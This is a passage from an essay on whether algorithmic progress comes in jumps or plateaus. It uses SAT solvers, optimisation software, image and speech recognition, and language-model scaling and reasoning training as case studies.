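Backtracking's weakness is that it can repeat the same failed guess many times. Suppose the host is also considering twenty other people, and the solver decides whether each of them comes before it gets to Bob. Each time it changes one of those decisions, it may guess again that Bob comes and run into the same contradiction. In the worst case, this happens for every combination of the twenty, or about a million times.

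A clause-learning solver traces each contradiction back to the guesses that caused it. Here the only cause is the guess that Bob comes, so the solver adds "Bob does not come" to its list of conditions and never tries him again. In harder problems the cause is usually a combination, such as "Dan and Eve cannot both come". The solver then jumps back to a guess that contributed to the failure, skipping the irrelevant ones in between. Modern solvers delete many learned conditions to keep the list manageable, so they sometimes repeat a failure.

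João Marques-Silva, who co-wrote the early clause-learning solver Grasp, timed solvers from different years on nine problems. Grace reproduces his results, five of which are shown here with times in seconds.

| Problem | Posit, 1994 | Grasp, 1996 | Chaff, 2003 | Minisat, 2003 | Picosat, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
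| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17 | 111 | 45 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99 | 72 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

On the first problem, Grasp was about 15,000 times as fast as Posit, which used backtracking without clause learning. The other problems became solvable at different times, except the last, which never did. Marques-Silva had picked problems that showed rapid progress, and it is unclear whether he ran all the solvers on the same computer.

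Clause learning is a borderline case under the criterion in the first section. The solver is guided by a record of its own failures, which older solvers did not have, and this suggests a new class of method. But alpha-beta pruning, which counts as part of the old class, also uses results from one branch to skip parts of another. I would still call clause learning new, because a learned condition applies everywhere in the search. It is harder to say whether clause learning ended a plateau, since regular competitions between SAT solvers began only in 2002, after it had already become dominant.

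### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared twenty years of software progress with twenty years of hardware progress. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and on another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem and 512 megabytes of memory on both machines. The table shows how many of 200 problems each one solved.

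| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | | 124 | 198 |

The old solvers together solved 87 problems on the old computer. Newer hardware alone raised this to 124, and so did newer software alone. Using both raised it to 198, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The total might have been higher if the set had contained more hard problems.

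All six solvers use clause learning, so nearly all of this software progress happened within one class of method. To compare different classes, Fichte and colleagues used solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's plain backtracking solver solved 4 problems and his clause-learning solver solved 98. Simplifying each problem before the search also helped, raising the backtracking solver's total to 45 and the clause-learning solver's to 104.

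How much faster hardware helped also depended on the solver. Grasp solved only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 won a 2019 competition but did worst of the new solvers on the old computer, perhaps because its developers had tuned it to modern machines, as chess programmers do. Developers had often used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which probably favoured the newer ones.

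### Progress between competitions

Grace looked at 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best time for solving a problem fell by an average of 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year. But the gains varied so widely that a problem was about as likely to need a tenth of its earlier time as nine tenths. About 6 per cent of the problems hardly changed, and a few took two to ten times as long.

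The pace varied between years too. Solving times fell by 13 per cent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 per cent a year from 2009 to 2011. The organisers changed computers in 2011, but Grace thought the difference was too large for that to explain. Solvers improved more on harder problems. They got 24 per cent faster each year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9 per cent on those that had taken less than a second. These averages leave out problems that went from unsolved to solved, so they miss the largest improvements.

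### Linear programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, subject to limits on weighted sums of the variables. A classic example is finding the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that solving a version with 77 foods by hand took 120 person-days using George Dantzig's 1947 simplex algorithm. The algorithm moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions, improving the cost as it goes.

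By the 1980s, most specialists thought that linear programming software was mature and that only faster machines would improve it much. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published a practical method that passes through the interior of the region of feasible solutions instead of along its edge. Bixby estimated that between 1988 and 2004, better software made linear programming 3,300 times as fast and better hardware made it 1,600 times as fast.

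The interior methods are a new class, because they examine different candidates from the simplex algorithm, but they may not fully explain why the stall ended. Simplex also improved enormously in the same years, and Bixby credits Karmarkar with reviving interest in it. A simplex variant from 1954 became one of the two leading methods, alongside the interior ones. The old class therefore still had much room for improvement, and part of the stall may have come from the belief that the subject was finished.

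Progress later slowed again. Gurobi (2017), in slides from a company that sells solvers, reports little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004.

### Mixed-integer programming

In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories a firm builds. Solvers usually ignore this requirement at first. If the best answer is to build 2.5 factories, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most two factories and another with at least three. It drops a branch when the best answer there, even with fractions allowed, is worse than a whole-number answer it has already found. This method, called branch-and-bound, was in commercial use by the mid-1960s.

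Several groups have measured how much the software improved. The table gives average speed-ups with hardware held fixed, all from *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). The last column converts them to yearly rates.

| Period | Solvers compared | Speed-up | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 68 times | 30% |
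| 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 12 times | 64% |
| 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 4.7 times | 17% |
| 2001–2020 | Best solver for each problem | about 50 times | about 22% |

The rows use different sets of problems, so comparisons between them are rough. Even so, much of the gain around 2000 seems to have come from one release. Gurobi credits CPLEX 6.5, from 1998, with a more than tenfold speed-up, though this is not an independent account, because two of Gurobi's founders led the work on that release. At the pace of 2002 to 2012, a tenfold gain would have taken about 15 years.

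Bixby writes that mixed-integer codes had changed little at a basic level from the 1970s to the late 1990s. Researchers had published many useful ideas in that period, but the commercial programs did not use them. CPLEX 6.5 combined thirty years of those ideas with some new ones. One important technique adds constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. The solver still used branch-and-bound, so I count this as a large jump within an old class of methods. The stall before it came more from a failure to implement ideas than from a shortage of them.

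Koch and colleagues ran solvers from about 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer. Software had become about nine times as fast for linear programs and fifty times as fast for mixed-integer ones. Running old software on old and new computers showed that hardware had become about 20 times as fast. These averages depend heavily on problems that the old solver cannot finish. If it stops after a day, nobody knows how much longer it needed. One collection had 149 such problems, which Koch and colleagues left out of the average, so the true improvement was larger. However, developers had tuned the newer solvers on well-known test problems, which biases the estimate upward.

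Unfinished problems can greatly affect the measured speedup. Grace concluded from tests of successive CPLEX versions that the software doubled in speed every year, which would make it about 65,000 times as fast in 2007 as in 1991. The direct comparison of the same versions in the table shows it was 68 times as fast. The 1991 version could solve only 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit, which probably explains much of the gap.

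### Why the totals look smooth

Individual problems tend to follow a different pattern from the averages. According to Koch and colleagues, a mixed-integer problem first becomes solvable, almost always because of better algorithms. It then gets steadily faster to solve until it is easy, and after that only hardware helps much. They describe a similar case in linear programming, where no solver could handle a problem with 29 million variables when it was published in 2008. The next year a solver solved it in 139 days, and about ten years later solving it took 16.5 hours.

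Averaging hides these steps when they come at different times. Suppose a test set has 200 problems, and each year seven of them become a thousand times as fast to solve while the other 193 stay the same. The usual average for speed-ups is the geometric mean, which here is the 200th root of the product of all 200 speed-ups. It rises by a steady 27 per cent a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites this kind of averaging as part of the reason progress in these solvers looked so smooth.

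An improvement that helps most problems at once shows up as a jump in the average, which is why CPLEX 6.5 stands out. A smooth average therefore suggests that most improvements help only some problems. This fits Koch and colleagues' description of the newer techniques, most of which exploit a special structure or fix a weakness on one type of problem.

Factoring whole numbers shows another way progress can look smooth. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year since the 1970s. The leading method changed during that time, but a new method is often only slightly better at the size where it first overtakes the old one, and its advantage grows with larger numbers. Later records also used roughly ten thousand times as much computing power as those in 1990, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from better methods.

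### A survey of algorithm families

Solvers may not be typical of software in general. One often-cited production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quote an estimate that algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000 to the speedup and hardware about 1,000, but they object to generalizing from one case.

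In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. The algorithms in each family all find exact solutions to the same problem. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case work grew more slowly with the input size, n.

One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Later ones needed n², then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that needs only n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement in five years. Computing Community Consortium (2024) puts the gain from hardware over thirty years at about 30,000 times. Any such algorithm has to read every number, which takes n steps, so the plateau since 1982 reflects this limit and not a failure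 of the method.

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement after the first algorithm. Some may already have been optimal, while others got little attention or remained too hard for large inputs. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because a new algorithm removed exponential growth in running time. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress came in a few large steps, while hardware improved smoothly.

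Among the 110 families that Sherry and Thompson could compare, the share that improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18 per cent for inputs of a thousand items to 30 per cent for a million and 43 per cent for a billion.

Sherry and Thompson's measure partly explains why progress looks so abrupt. It excludes constant-factor speedups, even tenfold ones, so gradual improvement does not appear. Clause learning would not count either, because the worst-case running time for SAT still grows exponentially. So nearly half of the families could look flat even if programs for some of them kept getting much faster in practice.

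### The influence of hardware on software

Even these experiments cannot fully separate software from hardware. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need fast computers to find out which ones work. This might explain why software gains in many fields are equivalent to doubling computing power every one or two years, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports.

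The history of mixed-integer programming offers some evidence that software gains can depend on hardware. An early solver ran on a computer that had only tape storage, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. Later machines let programmers use better search orders. If researchers compare the old solver with newer ones on a modern computer, they count that improvement as software progress, although new hardware made it possible.

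Hardware may be opening up new methods again. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, but *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a 2026 survey, covers graphics processors and AI among the newer techniques. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for new ways of writing a mixed-integer problem that make it easier to solve. This resembles the checkerboard puzzle in the first section, where a better representation removed most of the search. Such methods would certainly have a use, since Koch and colleagues mention several old problems that solvers still could not finish in a reasonable time unless someone reformulated them or wrote a special program.

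## Image and speech recognition before and after deep learning

Solvers need an exactly stated problem, but nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a dog, so recognition programs have to learn from labelled examples. Until about 2010, most of them learned only how to classify things from features, the measurements a program takes from a picture or recording, and people designed those features. Half a century earlier, Selfridge and Neisser had wanted programs that generate their own features. Such programs took over image and speech recognition between 2011 and 2014, after what looked like a stall.

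### Object detection with hand-built features

A typical image recognition program of 2010 worked on small patches of a picture. At each pixel it measured the direction in which brightness changed, and counted how often each direction occurred in the patch. SIFT and HOG features are two versions of these counts, which change little when the light changes or the object shifts slightly. The program matched each patch to the most similar of several thousand typical patches and tallied the matches for the whole picture and for parts of it. A trained classifier then used the tallies to decide whether the picture showed, say, a bicycle.

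PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that began in 2005, included a test of object detection. Programs had to draw a box around every object that belonged to one of 20 categories, such as cars, cats and potted plants. The score, called mean average precision, has a maximum of 100. A program scored well if the boxes it was most confident about were correct and it missed few objects.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) said that results on PASCAL VOC had "plateaued". Progress from 2010 to 2012 had been slow, with small gains from combining systems and slightly varying successful methods. Girshick and colleagues had a reason to describe the field this way, since they were introducing a competing method, R-CNN, but they called the slow progress generally acknowledged. The table gives scores on the 2010 test.

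| System | Source of its features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG | 33.4 |
| University of Amsterdam | Three kinds of SIFT | 35.1 |
| SegDPM | Part model combined with other systems | 40.4 |
| R-CNN, before adjusting its boxes | Learned by a network | 50.2 |
| R-CNN | Learned by a network | 53.7 |

Adding features helped little because a classifier can use only the information that the features preserve. If two pictures produce the same counts, training cannot teach the classifier to tell them apart. A second kind of edge count mostly repeats the information in the first. Adding counts of short contour shapes to HOG improved results by 2.5 points, and replacing HOG with counts of small patterns that a program had learned improved them by 4. Both methods still described small patches, which probably captured little about how the patches fit together into a wheel or a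 face.

R-CNN found candidate regions the same way the Amsterdam system did, about 2,000 per picture. It stretched or squeezed each region into a square and passed it through a neural network, which produced 4,096 numbers for a classifier to use. The Amsterdam system used about 360,000. Since both systems examined the same regions, most of the 15-point difference between them, measured before R-CNN adjusted its boxes, must come from the features.

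R-CNN's final score was 13.3 points above that of the best earlier system. That would be about ten years of progress if the older systems had been gaining 1.3 points a year. But progress described as "slow" could easily have been twice as fast, in which case the gain would be about five years of progress.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet competition

R-CNN's network came from a different competition, based on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures that people labelled by hand. From 2010, this yearly contest used about 1.2 million of the pictures, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program named five categories for each test picture and made an error if the correct one was not among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winners' error rates up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later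 ones.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox and a partner | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% in two years |

The runner-up in 2012 used hand-built features and had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The organisers had changed some categories in both years, so small differences between years mean little. But the new categories can't explain AlexNet's lead, since *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) also reports that AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0 per cent on the 2010 data.

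Whether this was a jump depends on how fast error was already falling. Between 2010 and 2012, the best error with hand-built features fell by 2 points. At that rate, AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points over the runner-up equalled about ten years of progress. But error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 alone, and at that rate AlexNet was about four years ahead of the 2011 winner. Two years of results are too few to show which estimate is better.

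In percentage points, 2012 brought by far the largest gain, but as a share of the remaining errors, the gains in 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's. On that measure, the record looks more like a change in the rate of progress that began in 2012. More people were also working on the problem. In 2013, 24 teams entered, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 entered in 2014.

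### An old method with new data and hardware

AlexNet is a convolutional network, in which a small grid of weights slides across the picture and responds wherever a certain pattern appears. A grid of three by three pixels in three colours has 27 weights. A unit connected to every point of a colour picture 227 pixels square would need 154,587, and it would have to learn the same pattern separately for every position. Later layers detect patterns in the output of earlier ones, so edges can combine into textures and then into parts of objects. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors on labelled pictures, so nobody has to design the features.

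Girshick and colleagues trace convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, which had no way to learn from labelled examples. Yann LeCun and others added one in the 1980s. Researchers used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s, then largely dropped them in favour of support vector machines, a kind of classifier that worked well with hand-built features. Krizhevsky and his colleagues later built a convolutional network with 60 million weights and trained it on graphics processors, which perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. They also used a simpler response function for the units, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them.

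These networks are a new class of method by the criterion in the first section, because their features come from labelled pictures and not from people's ideas about edges. But the class had existed for over twenty years when it ended the stall. The main changes around 2012 were a larger labelled dataset and faster hardware.

Data and hardware would not have been enough without the network. All the teams in 2012 had the same training pictures, and the Amsterdam team had already trained a classifier on a graphics processor for the 2011 contest. It used hand-built features, and its classification error was 31.0 per cent.

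The network also needed a lot of data. PASCAL VOC had about 20,000 pictures, too few to train a large network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues therefore trained R-CNN's network on ImageNet first and then on PASCAL. The second step added 8 points to its score on an earlier version of the PASCAL test. Having ImageNet did not guarantee that a network would do well. The Amsterdam team won ImageNet's own detection contest in 2013 with 22.6 points, using hand-built features and a network only to rescore the results at the end. An entry from Toronto that used a network scored 11.5. R-CNN later scored 31.4 on the same test.

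### Conversational speech

Speech programs had a similar division of labour. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual measurements. The program takes a slice of sound every hundredth of a second and describes it with 13 numbers, then condenses the numbers from nine neighbouring slices into 40. In older systems, a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell curves, estimated how well those 40 numbers fitted each of several thousand speech sounds. A hidden Markov model described which sounds could follow which. The program then searched for the most probable sentence, using heuristics to drop unpromising candidates. Letting IBM's program keep more candidates reduced its error rate by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so its search was not the main weakness.

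Researchers had made fast progress on easier kinds of speech. Makhoul and Schwartz reported in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (1994) that word error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade. Telephone conversations were harder, and the standard test for them was Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Saon and colleagues give Switchboard error rates of 43 per cent in 1995, 19.3 in 2000 and 15.2 in 2004. These figures come from different evaluations, but they suggest that errors fell by about 15 per cent a year in the late 1990s and about 6 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004.

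*Rest in Peas* (2010), a blog post by Robert Fortner, declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and that funders had withdrawn. The 2004 result suggests that he dated the stall too early. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, an industry reply, called the post poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. The reply fairly defends the technology's usefulness, but a useful technology can still have stopped improving. The loss of funding matters more, because if Fortner was right about it, slow progress after 2004 is only weak evidence that the methods had reached a limit.

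*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model. On one set of telephone calls, the error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. If the error rate had fallen by 6 per cent a year, the same reduction would have taken six or seven years.

However, that comparison was with a simple system that processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. The best older systems were far more elaborate. According to Saon and colleagues, much simpler systems using deep networks soon reached error rates of 12 to 14 per cent on Switchboard, only slightly better than the earlier 15.2 per cent. Deep networks therefore brought a large gain over comparable systems but a smaller one over the best earlier result. IBM's more elaborate network system then reached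 8.0 per cent in 2015.

Saon and colleagues suggest one reason the older method, Gaussian mixtures, had stopped improving. Gaussian mixtures need separate examples for each speech sound, and IBM had seen no benefit from distinguishing more than about 10,000 sounds. A neural network shares most of its weights between sounds, so it could make finer distinctions, and the best results came with 32,000 sounds.

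Neural networks were also an old idea in speech recognition. ISIP, a speech research institute, lists a 1996 workshop that tried combining them with the standard method. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) wrote that the basic structures in their record-setting Microsoft system had long been known but had only recently become the best models.

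### Scores near the limit

Much of the progress after AlexNet came from deeper networks. AlexNet had eight layers and GoogLeNet had 22, but adding more layers made networks hard to train. ResNet, a residual network, adds the input of each group of layers to its output, so the group only has to learn a correction. This made it possible to train a network with 152 layers. IBM and Microsoft soon used residual networks for speech as well.

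By 2017 there was little left to gain on ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues had tested two people on the task. The one who practised on 500 pictures had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, and the one who practised on 100 had an error rate of 12.0 per cent. The researchers examined the mistakes on 1,500 pictures and found five wrong labels. Some pictures also showed several objects from the list although only one counted as correct, which caused 24 of GoogLeNet's errors and 12 of the better person's. Together, these problems account for an error rate of 1 to 2 per cent. The 2017 winner's total error rate was 2.25 per cent, and the organisers retired the contest.

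Image recognition kept improving even as ImageNet scores saturated. On COCO, a harder detection test introduced in 2014, the best scores rose from under 40 in 2015 to over 60 by 2022. New methods also appeared. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and learns which squares to consider together. It slightly outperformed the best convolutional networks on ImageNet, where scores were already too high to show a large difference.

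Switchboard reached a similar point. Xiong and colleagues sent its recordings to a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers that it was a test. The transcribers got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong, and Microsoft's system got 5.8 per cent wrong. Only 17 months earlier, Saon and colleagues had predicted that systems would reach human accuracy within ten years. But IBM researchers disputed the result in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), because expert transcribers who took more care made fewer errors. On a related test, extremely careful transcribers had disagreed with each other on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the words. The best published system later reached an error rate of 4.3 per cent on Switchboard, so little is left to measure there.

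Speech recognition still had plenty of room to improve. On calls between friends and relatives, the same Microsoft system got 11.0 per cent of the words wrong. Awni (2017) pointed out in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* that the Switchboard test consists of only 40 conversations between native English speakers.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from chess, Go, speech and vision. He argued that researchers often build their own knowledge into programs, which always helps at first but later plateaus and even holds back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit ever cheaper computing power. This is a more specific version of the jumps-and-plateaus claim, because it predicts which class of method will stall and which will end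 the stall.

Image recognition fits well. Hand-built features worked, stopped improving much, and lost to networks that learned their own features with far more computation.

Speech recognition fits Sutton's argument less well. He counts hidden Markov models as a success because they beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s. Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010), a summary of Fortner's post, quotes an IBM researcher's joke that "Every time I fire a linguist my system improves". Yet progress with this statistical method, which learned from data, slowed after 2000. The method relied on hand-built features, but IBM's neural networks of 2015 still used much the same ones. The main change was from one learned model to another, so the kind of method Sutton favors can also plateau.

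Human knowledge sometimes helped progress. IBM's researchers recommended starting with a good system of the older kind to label each slice of sound for the network to learn from. Microsoft's team borrowed an idea from the brain's auditory cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to be active together, and reduced errors by 5 to 10 per cent in some of its early systems. Sutton could explain these gains as short-term, but he never says how long the short term lasts, so he could say the same of any field where human knowledge is ahead.

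Soon after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that convolution is itself built-in knowledge, because people designed these networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton concedes in the essay that modern networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". One could defend him by saying that convolution assumes much less than SIFT does, and the vision transformer partly supports this defence. It has no convolutional layers of the usual kind, so it has to learn more about pictures from examples. When researchers trained it on ImageNet alone, which has about a million pictures, it did slightly worse than residual networks of similar size. It overtook them after training on much larger collections, the largest with about 300 million pictures, so the built-in knowledge stopped being an advantage once there was enough data.

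Labels are another kind of human knowledge. Sutton explains progress mainly by the falling cost of computation, but AlexNet would have had too little to learn from if people had not labeled ImageNet's pictures one by one.

The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This is limited evidence that the principles are correct, because researchers can adopt a popular approach whether or not it works best. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks which problems this holds for. PASCAL VOC suggests part of an answer. R-CNN's network could overcome that dataset's shortage of labelled pictures only by training first on ImageNet, which contained a million similar ones. In a field without such a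 collection, hand-built features might have stayed ahead for much longer.

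## Language models, from scaling to reasoning training

Image recognition could not improve quickly until people had labelled millions of pictures. A language model needs no such labels, because it learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, which already contains the answer. Developers could therefore keep enlarging both the network and its training data. They also learned to predict fairly accurately how much each enlargement would help.

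### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 14 per cent chance would have a loss of about 1.97. No model can reach a loss of zero, because what people write isn't fully predictable.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

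L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text. The estimated values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 (this b is not a branching factor).

The small exponents cause diminishing returns. To halve the model-size term A/N^a, a developer has to multiply the parameters by 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7.

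| Parameters | Model-size term | Reduction since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | |
| 7.7 billion | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 59 billion | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 453 billion | 0.044 | 0.044 |

With the amount of text fixed, each row takes 7.7 times as much computation as the one before and removes half as much loss. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, later refitted the formula and put b at about 0.37, which lowers the factor of 12 to 6.6. Their value for a was almost the same.

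The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters (N) and training tokens (D), since training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text, for a predicted loss of 1.99. It then used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94. This small difference in loss accompanied a larger difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly and Gopher 60 per cent.

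Under the formula, loss falls smoothly, without jumps or plateaus. If a developer's computation grows 4.5-fold every year, about the pace of the largest training runs in the early 2020s, and the developer divides the increase evenly between parameters and text, both terms shrink by about a fifth each year. As with tree search, steady improvement requires exponentially growing resources. The law has held over a wide range, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

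### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and particular abilities can change quite differently as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

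In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden ability to add. The same effect appears with the finished tasks in the first section's invented example.

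They tested this in three ways. First, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the curve became smooth. With enough test questions, even the small models did better than chance. Next, they examined a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, where over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the right option received the highest probability. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

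Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of the emergent tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving while accuracy stayed near chance. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found thresholds that remained under continuous scores. They compared models by training loss instead of size, and performance on MMLU and some mathematics tests stayed at chance until loss fell below about 2.2. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found a sudden change in the loss itself. Early in training, small transformers abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time, and their loss curves showed a bump.

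All-or-nothing scores matter when only a complete answer is useful, so a jump in usefulness can be real despite the metric objection. Because of that objection, though, the jump is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A jump as models get bigger is also different from a jump over time. Developers released models that differed greatly in size, so a steep curve could look like a leap between two products. Better training can also change the size at which a jump occurs. Wei and colleagues noted 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter model beat chance although older models with 137 billion and 175 billion parameters had not.

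### The stall claims of late 2024

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and by November 2024 many people thought progress had stalled. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's essay *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, collected their evidence. OpenAI's employees had reportedly found that a new model code-named Orion improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that gains from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had plateaued. Hoel added that scores on MMLU had barely moved since early 2023 and that developers were running out of good text.

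The MMLU evidence is poor because the test was close to saturation. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent, the best models of mid-2024 scored about 88.7, and a later check found errors in some 6 per cent of the questions. Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, is better evidence, but OpenAI trained it with perhaps ten times GPT-4's computation, while outside estimates put the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about seventy times. Under the scaling law, a smaller increase should bring a smaller gain, so Orion could disappoint people even if the law still held.

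As a remedy, the companies were promoting models that spend longer on each answer. Hoel thought this amounted to search, the method behind the "mostly-stuck AI of the 70s, 80s, and 90s", and recalled Lighthill's warning about the combinatorial explosion. A model that generates many answers and picks one is still limited by the quality of the answers it generates. Hoel compared this approach to replacing one Einstein with a thousand physics undergraduates, and expected it to bring much slower progress than before.

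### What reasoning training changed

OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, writing out its working before it answers. Training then makes working that led to correct answers more likely and other working less likely. This is reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo Zero had used to learn from wins and losses.

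OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in January 2025. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these scores. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

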